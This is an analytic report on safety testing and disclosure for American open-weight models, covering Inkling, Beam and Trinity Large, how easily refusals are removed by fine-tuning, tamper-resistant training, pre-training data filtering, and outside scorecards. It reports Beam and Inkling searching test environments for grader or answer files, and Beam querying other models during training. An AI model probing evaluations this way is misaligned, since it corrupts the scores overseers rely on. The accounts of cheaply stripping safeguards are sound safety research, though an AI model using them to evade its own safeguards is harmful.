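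Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with CBRN weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. This outside testing was broader than what Google or IBM described for their open models, but Thinking Machines Lab reports all four results in a single sentence. According to the company, the testers either found no capability that would meaningfully add to real-world risk or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The second finding is about refusals, which the company says are not a durable safeguard. The sentence does not specify what FAR.AI found in biology.

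Reflection later published some of the missing numbers. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen open-weight models on the text questions of a virology troubleshooting test. Inkling scored 55.5%, about one question behind GLM-5.2, the only model that did better, at 56.4%. The claim that Inkling did not extend what open models could do therefore holds on this test, though narrowly. The comparison left out 172 of the benchmark's 279 questions because they require images. Inkling can read images, and someone with a failed experiment might well send it a photograph. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio made dangerous help easier to use, but it reports no result.

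### Staged release and data filtering at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines proposes that developers release powerful models in stages. Defenders would get early access, then the public would get a monitored service, and developers would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. A hosted fine-tuning service could be an intermediate step, since the provider can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Thinking Machines offers such a service, Tinker, so it would profit from this arrangement, though its reasoning is sound.

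Thinking Machines Lab did not follow the proposed sequence of stages with Inkling. The weights were on Hugging Face and the model was on Tinker at launch, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling-Small came closer, because the company previewed it at Inkling's launch and held back the weights for about two weeks of testing. Skipping stages for a model that adds little risk is consistent with the proposal, but the company had no rule for when it would have to slow down. It says it still has to work out what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, and promises a framework with "stop conditions".

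The company is unusually frank about data filtering in its later account. The Inkling card says only that data processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", which doesn't establish what, if anything, was removed. In the later account, the company calls the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge an open research question and claims no such safeguard for Inkling. It says the method might work in fields such as biology, where a meaningful share of the knowledge consists of particular protocols and results that a model has to learn from text. It also concedes that a capable model might work out what the filter removed.

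### Beam

Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), the company promised evaluations of capabilities and risks before release, security research against misuse, and "responsible deployment standards". It later advertised in *Member of Technical Staff* for a safety researcher to act as a "critical gatekeeper", checking that every release met the company's risk thresholds before it shipped.

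Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Turing Post. It had planned to publish its safety results at the same time. *Beam Model Technical Report* is dated November, but Reflection may have released an earlier version with the weights.

Reflection's biology results are among the most useful that any American developer published for an open-weight model. The company named the twelve models it compared with Beam, ran every automated test three times, and gave human scores for the knowledge tests.

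| Test | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems (World-Class Biology) | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only (VCT) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Designing DNA fragments for later assembly | None given | 82.1% | 100% (three models, including Inkling) |

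The human reference scores come from biologists with relevant expertise, who often answered questions in their own field. Every model beat those scores on the pathogen test. But these tests use written questions, and as Reflection points out, a high score doesn't show that a model can improve someone's work in a laboratory. The fragment test is more practical, because the model has to use software to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a company could make and a scientist could rejoin. It has only ten sequences, and Beam solved all ten at least once.

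Reflection and Meta both tested Kimi K3 on molecular biology and human pathogens, and their scores differ by only 0.4 points on each test. This agreement makes it more reasonable to compare Beam with the first Muse Spark, which Meta had rated high risk before safeguards. Beam scored about five points higher on pathogens, two points higher on virology and six points lower on molecular biology, although the companies may have used different versions of the tests. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, as it did in the other three risk areas it examined.

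Both ratings can be correct because they measure different things. Meta's rating was based on whether the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Under Reflection's Open Safety Framework, a Limited rating means a model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A very dangerous model could therefore be rated Limited if others like it were already available. Beam's result on the pathogen test is a mild example. Beam ranked first but added almost nothing beyond GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7%, even though both models scored nearly twice the human reference.

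Reflection ran the biology tests on Beam with its refusals in place. Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced research problems, and Reflection also reports its accuracy on the ones it answered, 39.8%. This is a simple correction for refusals, but it leaves out the refused questions, which may be the most hazardous. Reflection's account of the biology tests doesn't describe a version of Beam with its refusals removed. Making one would have cost far less than training Beam and would have allowed Reflection to measure its accuracy on all the problems directly.

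During the DNA task, Beam and Inkling searched their test environments for information about the evaluation more than the other models did. Beam looked for file names suggesting graders or expected answers. Neither model found anything that could have helped, and *Beam Model Technical Report* disclosed the episode. Testers of such models have to check how a model reached its score. According to Help Net Security, Beam had also begun to query other language models when it had web access during training. Doing this during a test could inflate its score if testers don't block it.

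To teach the model when to refuse requests, Reflection trained one copy for safety and another for general ability, then trained the final model to imitate both. Reinforcement learning raised the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Combining the two copies then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%, giving up about half of the safety gain to recover most of the lost usefulness. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones on Iris Safety Evaluations, Reflection's own test, which the company promised to release.

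Reflection filtered pornography and sensitive personal data from Beam's pre-training text. It says future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that it did not filter Beam's data specifically for hazardous biology. Outside testing before deployment included a cyber evaluation by the security company Irregular and attacks by Gray Swan, which specialises in eliciting unsafe behaviour from models. Gray Swan also supplied some of the attack data for Beam's safety training, so its tests may have resembled attacks Beam had already been trained on.

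### Trinity Large

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) presents evaluations of ability and speed. It gives ten scores for the base model and five for Trinity Large Preview, the instruction-following version. The scores measure general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and factual accuracy. None of the report's evaluations tests for refusals or dangerous capabilities.

Arcee describes its post-training as "relatively light" because it had spent most of its computing time on pre-training, and it calls Preview a preliminary release. Arcee filtered the instruction examples for quality, formatting and length. Another company, DatologyAI, prepared all the pre-training data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Much of this text was made by rewriting good web pages in several styles. If a hazardous paper was among those pages, the model may have been trained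 on several versions of it. The account of the data doesn't mention a filter for hazardous material, though either company may have used one.

| | Inkling | Beam | Trinity Large Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | CBRN, hacking and loss of control; no scores | Biology, with scores and baselines; also chemistry, hacking and loss of control | None among the listed evaluations |
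| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes, to remove refusals; no scores | None described for the biology tests | None described |
| Filter for hazardous science | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; filters for individual harms planned | Not disclosed |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 78.0% on FORTRESS | 88.9% on Reflection's own test | None among the listed evaluations |
| Outside testers | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Gray Swan, Irregular and others | None named in the evaluations |

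### American models on Chinese bases

Some startups avoid the cost of pre-training by starting from another developer's weights, often those of a Chinese company. Prime Intellect, which managed the computing clusters for Trinity, made INTELLECT-3 in 2025 by post-training GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Deep Cogito built its largest model on a DeepSeek base.

An American company that builds on a Chinese base model can test its finished model as thoroughly as any other developer can. But it usually can't find out what the base model was trained on, so it can't say whether that data was filtered. If the base model's developer published no dangerous-capability results, the American company also has no earlier results to build on. Each developer can then assume that safety documentation is the other's job, even though the American company tested at most its own additions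 and the Chinese company never saw the finished model.

A startup that post-trains a Chinese base model can reasonably argue that anyone could already download the base, so its release adds only what the new training added. That may still be a lot, as the jump in science scores between Granite 4.1 and 4.2 shows. The startup could measure its contribution by running the same hazardous questions on the base and the finished model, with refusals removed from both. This test needs no information from the Chinese developer and would provide the named baseline that most marginal-risk arguments lack.

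Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in post-training, Axios reports. Such data can introduce faults, as Ai2's preference data did in OLMo 2. Inkling doesn't seem to have inherited Kimi K2.5's weakness on FORTRESS, where Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% on dangerous requests and Inkling scored 78.0%. Thinking Machines intends to use only its own post-training data for its next model, according to The Indian Express.

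### Low refusal as a selling point

Nous Research, which develops the Hermes models, treats willingness to answer as an advantage. It released Hermes 4, built mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1, in August 2025. For that release, it created a test of requests that other models commonly refuse and gave credit for answering them. The largest Hermes 4 model answered a little over half when it reasoned first, far more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. For a few subjects, including suicide and harm to children, Nous instead counted a refusal as correct.

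Nous wants a model to follow its user's values instead of its maker's. A model that follows its maker's values may lecture a novelist writing about a poisoner or a security engineer testing her own network. Caution can make models less helpful with harmless requests. In the Inkling card, Claude Fable 5 has by far the best score on dangerous FORTRESS requests but scores only 55.1% on the harmless ones. Beam, which Reflection trained specifically to avoid needless refusals, still failed to answer nearly a fifth of harmless requests. Nous can also argue that refusals mostly inconvenience honest people, because a determined attacker can remove them from an open model.

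That last argument is strong only for skilled attackers. Most people use a model unmodified, often inside an app someone else built. A distressed teenager won't fine-tune a chatbot before asking it about self-harm, and an impulsive person may give up after one refusal. Nous partly concedes this point through its own exceptions. An app's developer can add a filter, but then protection depends on the developer choosing to do so.

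If refusals provide little security, the case for releasing a model has to rest on what the model can do. A developer that trains for low refusal therefore has more reason than others to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation, and would find one easier to run because refusals would hide less of what the model knows. A low refusal rate doesn't make a weak model dangerous, but nobody outside the company can tell how weak the model is without a capability test.

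### Why some documents are so thin

Staff size appears to explain only part of how much these companies disclosed. Thinking Machines had about 200 employees, and Reflection had around 230 according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Both are far smaller than Google but disclosed more about dangerous capabilities in their open models than Google did for Gemma 4. Arcee is much smaller than either. A few dozen people probably couldn't manage four outside reviews, but they could run a public test and publish the score.

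Cost only partly explains why a startup might not run specialist biology tests. Writing new questions with dozens of scientists is expensive, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed, but running existing ones is not. Reflection's four knowledge tests have 503 questions in total, so three runs produce 1,509 answers. At the maximum length Reflection allowed, that is about 99 million tokens per model, compared with 23.8 trillion for Beam's pre-training. Access to the questions, grading and staff time add to the cost, but a company that can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can afford it.

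Limited capability is a better reason for a short document. Arcee's Trinity Large Preview scored 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while Inkling scored 87.2%. Arcee could plausibly have argued in one paragraph that its model added no meaningful risk to what was already available. Its report compares the base model's ability with GLM-4.5 Base's, but the evaluation and discussion sections don't compare the two models' risks.

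When training became unstable, Arcee's team made six changes at once because it had "very limited time", and it never established which of them had worked. Lack of time also limited its work on post-training and on long documents. Arcee doesn't say that it skipped safety tests for lack of time, but a team that could not isolate the cause of its main training failure may well have put other checks aside too.

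The evidence on whether investors shortened safety tests is circumstantial and inconclusive. Reflection had held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), and FutureSearch puts its spending on one computing lease at roughly $150 million a month. Reflection also announced that the weights would come out in October while its safety testing was still under way, which would have made a long delay embarrassing. But the two startups with the largest known financial commitments also published the most, so money may have paid for safety work as well as creating pressure to release.

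Whether a developer has a legal duty can depend on how much computing it used in training. The lack of such a duty may explain why a company could publish so little, but not why others published more. Thinking Machines says it tested Inkling because the weights can't be recalled and anyone can remove the model's refusals. It cites no law as a reason. The same reasons applied equally to Arcee, so the two companies' disclosures seem to differ mostly because of priorities and resources.

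## Whether filtered data and built-in safeguards survive modification

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a safeguard inside the weights protects against deliberate misuse only if it survives retraining. Developers and researchers have tried three such safeguards: refusal training, data filtering, and tamper-resistant training, which adjusts the weights to slow any later retraining towards harmful behaviour. American developers routinely report refusal training and sometimes report filtering, but they almost never claim that either would survive an attack.

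### What the developers claim

Casper and colleagues read the reports and model cards for the most popular 2025 models from ten organisations, chosen by their downloads on Hugging Face. Five of the models were American: Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. None of the ten documents mentions tamper-resistant training. Ai2 presents Olmo 3's refusal scores without claiming that they would survive further training, and Thinking Machines says that Inkling's refusals are not a durable safeguard. None of these seven American developers claimed that its safeguards resist retraining, though the evidence for Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft comes from documents from before mid-October 2025. Any of the seven may have tried tamper-resistant training without writing about it.

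All five American documents cover data curation for safety, from a few sentences for Gemma 3 to a dedicated section for Granite 3.3. But Casper and colleagues found that some of the longer passages describe adding safety examples later in training rather than removing hazardous text at the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering pre-training data gave precise details of how they had checked that the filtering worked.

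Meta used the strongest wording, reporting "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" when it released Muse Spark Open. This could mean that the safeguards survive modification, but it could equally describe only the model as Meta shipped it. OpenAI's main claim for gpt-oss assumes the safeguards will fail and relies instead on the limits of what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues report that it "underperforms OpenAI o3" even after they trained it for misuse.

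### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, and it uses far fewer examples than pre-training. An attacker therefore has to reverse only a fairly shallow change in the model's behaviour.

The most systematic test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several from Meta's Llama 3 family. It tries 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, as a persistent attacker might. It scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully compliant, specific and convincing. It counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

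That last condition matters because an attack can make a model comply with harmful requests while damaging it so badly that few attackers would want to use it. When the researchers dropped the condition, one attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the condition in place, every one of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried were no more resistant. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though less. A hospital that adapts a model to its clinical notes may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and should repeat its refusal tests afterwards.

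People have also done this outside the laboratory. The hundreds of gpt-oss copies without refusals that Özcan and colleagues counted began to appear soon after its release. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with refusals removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security services, told the reporters that this work once required a senior specialist and that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or for what purpose, and many users probably just dislike being lectured.

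Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort potential attackers into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard that stops 99% of would-be attackers may therefore protect very little if one of the remaining 1% publishes a modified copy.

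### Training meant to resist retraining

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for making safeguards harder to remove. Some simulate an attacker during training and reward the model for staying safe afterwards. Others try to disrupt how the model internally processes hazardous subjects, or to remove its knowledge of them, an approach called unlearning. Most of these methods start from a finished model, so a developer could in principle add one to an existing release without repeating the expensive part of training.

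*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR, an early and influential method, as the first to withstand rigorous attacks, which its inventors ran themselves. Hossain and colleagues retested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the protected weights that the inventors had published. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, a modest gain. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

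Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences, including TAR, to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing. Attackers could still get harmful answers from those models. Four other defences barely changed the average result of malicious attacks on the two models that already had safety or assistant training.

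The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any model below 0.82. The weaker attack is a reasonable model of a company whose fine-tuning data contains some unpleasant customer messages, but not of a criminal. A developer could therefore honestly offer Booster as protection against accidents if it stated that limit.

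Defences typically do better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When separate teams attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. Even careful, honest inventors have to choose which attacks to test, and a method trained against one set of attacks tends to do well on similar ones, but an attacker can choose a different kind. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject, which suggests that the knowledge was still hidden in the weights.

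### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering should last longer, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with the same design but different data. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they used a language model to list terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms.

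The strictest filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main collection. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, so the extra computing is a weak reason not to try it.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta and Ai2 also used. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and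 common sense.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only by post-training methods. The main post-training defence in the comparison was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text instead, whereas the filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't change. A business could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring what the developer left out.

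A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

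O'Brien and colleagues argue, as a partial defence, that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. I expect that to hold for a single fact in an abstract, which is what they tested, but much less for a long project.

Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for specialist answers better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would also be worse at finding and combining the right papers. Nobody has tested this directly in large models. This matters for American releases because developers now build most of them to use search tools.

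The attack also took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a budget at least ten thousand times larger. The 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the text on which each model first trained. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering works much better than the alternatives, but not that it would stop a determined group.

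The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, while Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. A more capable model might work out some of the filtered-out material from ordinary biology, or relearn it from fewer examples.

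### Newer methods, tested on small models

Later experiments partly support the second worry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models needed less retraining, relative to their pre-training compute, to recover the missing knowledge. The protection that unlearning provided shrank even faster with model size, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew.

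The filtering method also made a large difference. In the largest models, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to overcome the removal of whole documents as to undo RMU, a leading unlearning method. Overcoming the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as many as undoing RMU. The first figure is well below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, filters and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer can't claim the better figure just because it filtered its data.

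Filtering needs accurate labels, and a classifier labeling trillions of tokens will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an alternative called SGTM, which confines unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete them afterwards. Restoring the deleted knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as restoring it in a strictly filtered model. The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge, which could have made it look more resistant than it was, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning test on filtered models with matching general ability. SGTM was at least as resistant as those models.

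Casper and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pre-training than after it. Glarou and Jaggi tried this eight months later in *DETER* (2026). They filtered medical text out of the training data, then interrupted normal training with steps that trained the model to predict such text poorly. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone.

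A factor of 20 is a large improvement, although the model did somewhat worse on text the researchers wanted it to keep. They report that this trade-off improved as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. Nobody outside the team has yet reported breaking *DETER*, but earlier methods also looked strong at that stage.

### What remains unsolved

Whether data filtering lasts seems to depend heavily on what is removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing text about a whole scientific field can leave a durable gap in a model's knowledge, while removing toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. Hacking is even harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that made a model useless for attacks might also make it useless to a hospital's security team. Evidence from biology is therefore of little help to buyers judging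 a developer's claim that it has made its model safe in cybersecurity.

Researchers also don't know how thorough a filter must be for a very large model, which may learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. Web text comes in hundreds of languages, and a filter built on English terms could remove a procedure in English but leave it in Russian. A developer may discover that a filter is bad only after a training run costing millions of dollars.

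Most tests of durability use fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including merging two models, compressing a model to fit on smaller hardware, and training a new model on the original's answers. They found no work that tested tamper-resistant methods against determined attackers using these techniques. Compression is a particular concern because many ordinary users download compressed copies.

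The most basic uncertainty is whether any achievable resistance to modification would matter. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the cost of computing may be a trivial barrier. The main obstacle, if there is one, may be identifying and collecting the right training text. That would be hard for a novice but probably not for a trained biologist, who also needs less help from the model.

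### What a credible claim would report

Casper and colleagues do not set out a checklist for developers, but the problems they describe imply one.

1. **What the safeguard covers.** For a filter, this means the subjects, the amount of text removed, and a comparison with a similar model trained on unfiltered text.
2. **The attack budget.** Steps alone are ambiguous because a step can process one example or thousands. A developer should also give tokens, chip-hours and cost, and say how hard it was to assemble the data.
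3. **The types of attack.** The tests should go beyond one fine-tuning recipe, search for the settings that work best, and include an attacker who supplies documents or a search tool.
4. **The effect on useful ability.** Readers need scores before the safeguard, after it, and after the attack. Otherwise a developer could make a model look safe by making it incompetent.
5. **Independent replication.** A separate team should attack the model with full access to the weights, preferably before release, and be free to publish a success.

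OpenAI stated in the gpt-oss model card that it filtered hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the pre-training data. This is a good test case because it is among the more specific filtering claims by an American developer, and because OpenAI published far more about retraining than its competitors did.

| Requirement | What OpenAI disclosed about the gpt-oss filter |
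|---|---|
| Coverage | The subjects, and that the filters came from GPT-4o; no amount removed and no unfiltered twin |
| Attack budget | An example budget for the imagined attacker, but not what its own attack cost |
| Types of attack | Fine-tuning with a browser; no attempt to restore the filtered documents |
| Effect on ability | No separate measurement of what the filter did |
| Replication | SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version; no outside team repeated the attack before release |

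The claim meets none of the five requirements in full. Casper and colleagues read OpenAI's results as a sign that the filtering was ineffective. That may be too harsh, because the comparison with o4-mini was rough. OpenAI did not claim that the filter had left a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, and its case for release didn't depend on one.

OpenAI could have tested the filter directly by training two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and attacking both. Under common assumptions about chip efficiency, training each model in *Deep Ignorance* would take roughly 16,000 hours on an Nvidia H100. Two such models would need less than 2% of the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

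## How outside scorecards rate these developers

Checking even one claim, such as OpenAI's about its data filter, means reading several long documents, so buyers and journalists often rely on organisations that read them and publish a score. Two ratings cover several American developers: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose, and the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade how companies manage risk. Both are based mainly on each company's leading model. OpenAI's and Google's leading models are closed, so the raters did not score gpt-oss or Gemma in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

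### How the transparency index works

Academic researchers run the transparency index. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people get and use it. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. IBM earned one by estimating that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, which is useful to economists but unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

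Seven companies, including IBM, Meta, Google and OpenAI, wrote their own reports on a flagship model they had chosen with the researchers. Two members of the team then scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many went on to argue their case by email and in meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained almost 10 points. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

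Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Wan and colleagues list some of the excuses they heard but do not name the companies that gave them. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. The second excuse is weak, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

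The researchers scored six other companies from public documents without their cooperation, so they could have done the same for Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia would have been interesting to include because it publishes so much of its training data. The index also excludes non-profits, on the grounds that their practices differ from companies'. That rules out Ai2, which would probably have earned most of the points for training data.

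### How the safety index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies by expert judgement instead of a count. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

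Companies can add information through a survey, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered in 2026. The institute's description of its method includes no later round for contesting grades, so companies have less influence over the result than they do in the transparency index.

The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these documents. The indicators cover whether a company looks for risks systematically, whether it turns vague statements about acceptable risk into measurable thresholds, how it reduces the risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. SaferAI also supplied much of the evidence, but the institute's experts did the scoring. In 2026 they gave OpenAI a C+ for its framework, Google a C and Meta a C-.

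The experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the gpt-oss tests. They could not tell who at Google has the authority to stop a release. They criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over releases. The criticism about thresholds applies more to Meta's biology rules than to its cybersecurity rules, which include some numbers. In August, two months after the experts received the evidence, Zuckerberg promised the board a role.

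Framework ratings have another limit for open-weight models, because a company can have a good framework and decide that it doesn't cover a particular release. Meta decided that its framework didn't cover Muse Glimmer.

### The scores

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history. Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group with scores from 26 to 46. The table shows the share of points they earned on the topics most relevant here, followed by their 2026 grades on the safety index.

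| | IBM | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency index, 2025** | | | | |
| Model scored | Granite 3.3 (open) | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | o3 (closed) | Llama 4 (open) |
| Change in total since 2024 | Up at least 10 | −6 | −14 | −29 |
| How it acquired its data | 100% | 33% | 8% | 33% |
| What the data contains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Risks | 100% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
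| **Safety index, summer 2026** | | | | |
| Model assessed | Not rated | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Muse Spark (closed) |
| Risk assessment | Not rated | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Overall, out of 4.3 | Not rated | 2.01 (C) | 2.28 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

The changes in scores since 2024 are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that they also made several others harder to satisfy. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, and some of that fall must come from the stricter test. But Google was scored on the same new indicators as Meta and lost only 6 points. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025, and a harder test can't explain so large a change in rank.

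Ratings on the safety index changed less. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, with a score just below the 2.3 boundary, and Google stayed at a C. Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth.

Neither index scores Microsoft, Nvidia, Ai2, Thinking Machines, Reflection or Arcee, and the safety index leaves out IBM as well. Of the two smaller companies in the transparency index, AI21 Labs is Israeli, and Writer is American but offered its flagship model only through an API. Both indices scored the American startup xAI on closed versions of its Grok models. So neither index's latest edition scores an open-weight model from an American startup. Amazon scored 39 on the transparency index for a closed model, more than a year before it released Ergo.

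### How the Llama 4 card became a grade

Llama 4 was Meta's model in both 2025 editions of the safety index, so it shows how the experts grade an open-weight release. One of the six risk assessment indicators is whether a company evaluated dangerous capabilities before release. The institute's staff checked Meta's model card for this.

In the Llama 4 model card, Meta said experts had designed tests of whether the model could help malicious people use chemical, biological and similar weapons. It also said it had tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit security flaws. It gave no results for either set of tests.

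In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded "Yes" for both subjects, but added "minimal details" and "no quantitative results". It recorded "None" for AI research and for scheming (a model deceiving its developers). By the institute's count, Meta's card was 14.5 pages when printed, with one page on severe risks, while OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 16 pages on those risks. In its winter edition, the institute similarly noted that Meta disclosed no risk rating, method or scope for the chemical and biological tests.

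Each expert read this entry alongside the other five indicators, which cover how hard the company tried to draw out dangerous abilities, trials with human volunteers, independent review, outside testing and bug bounties, and then gave the whole domain one letter grade. The institute sets no fixed weights, but if an expert weighted all six indicators equally, the dangerous-capability tests would determine one thirty-sixth of a company's overall grade. At that weight, publishing a full set of biology results for Llama 4 would have barely changed Meta's position.

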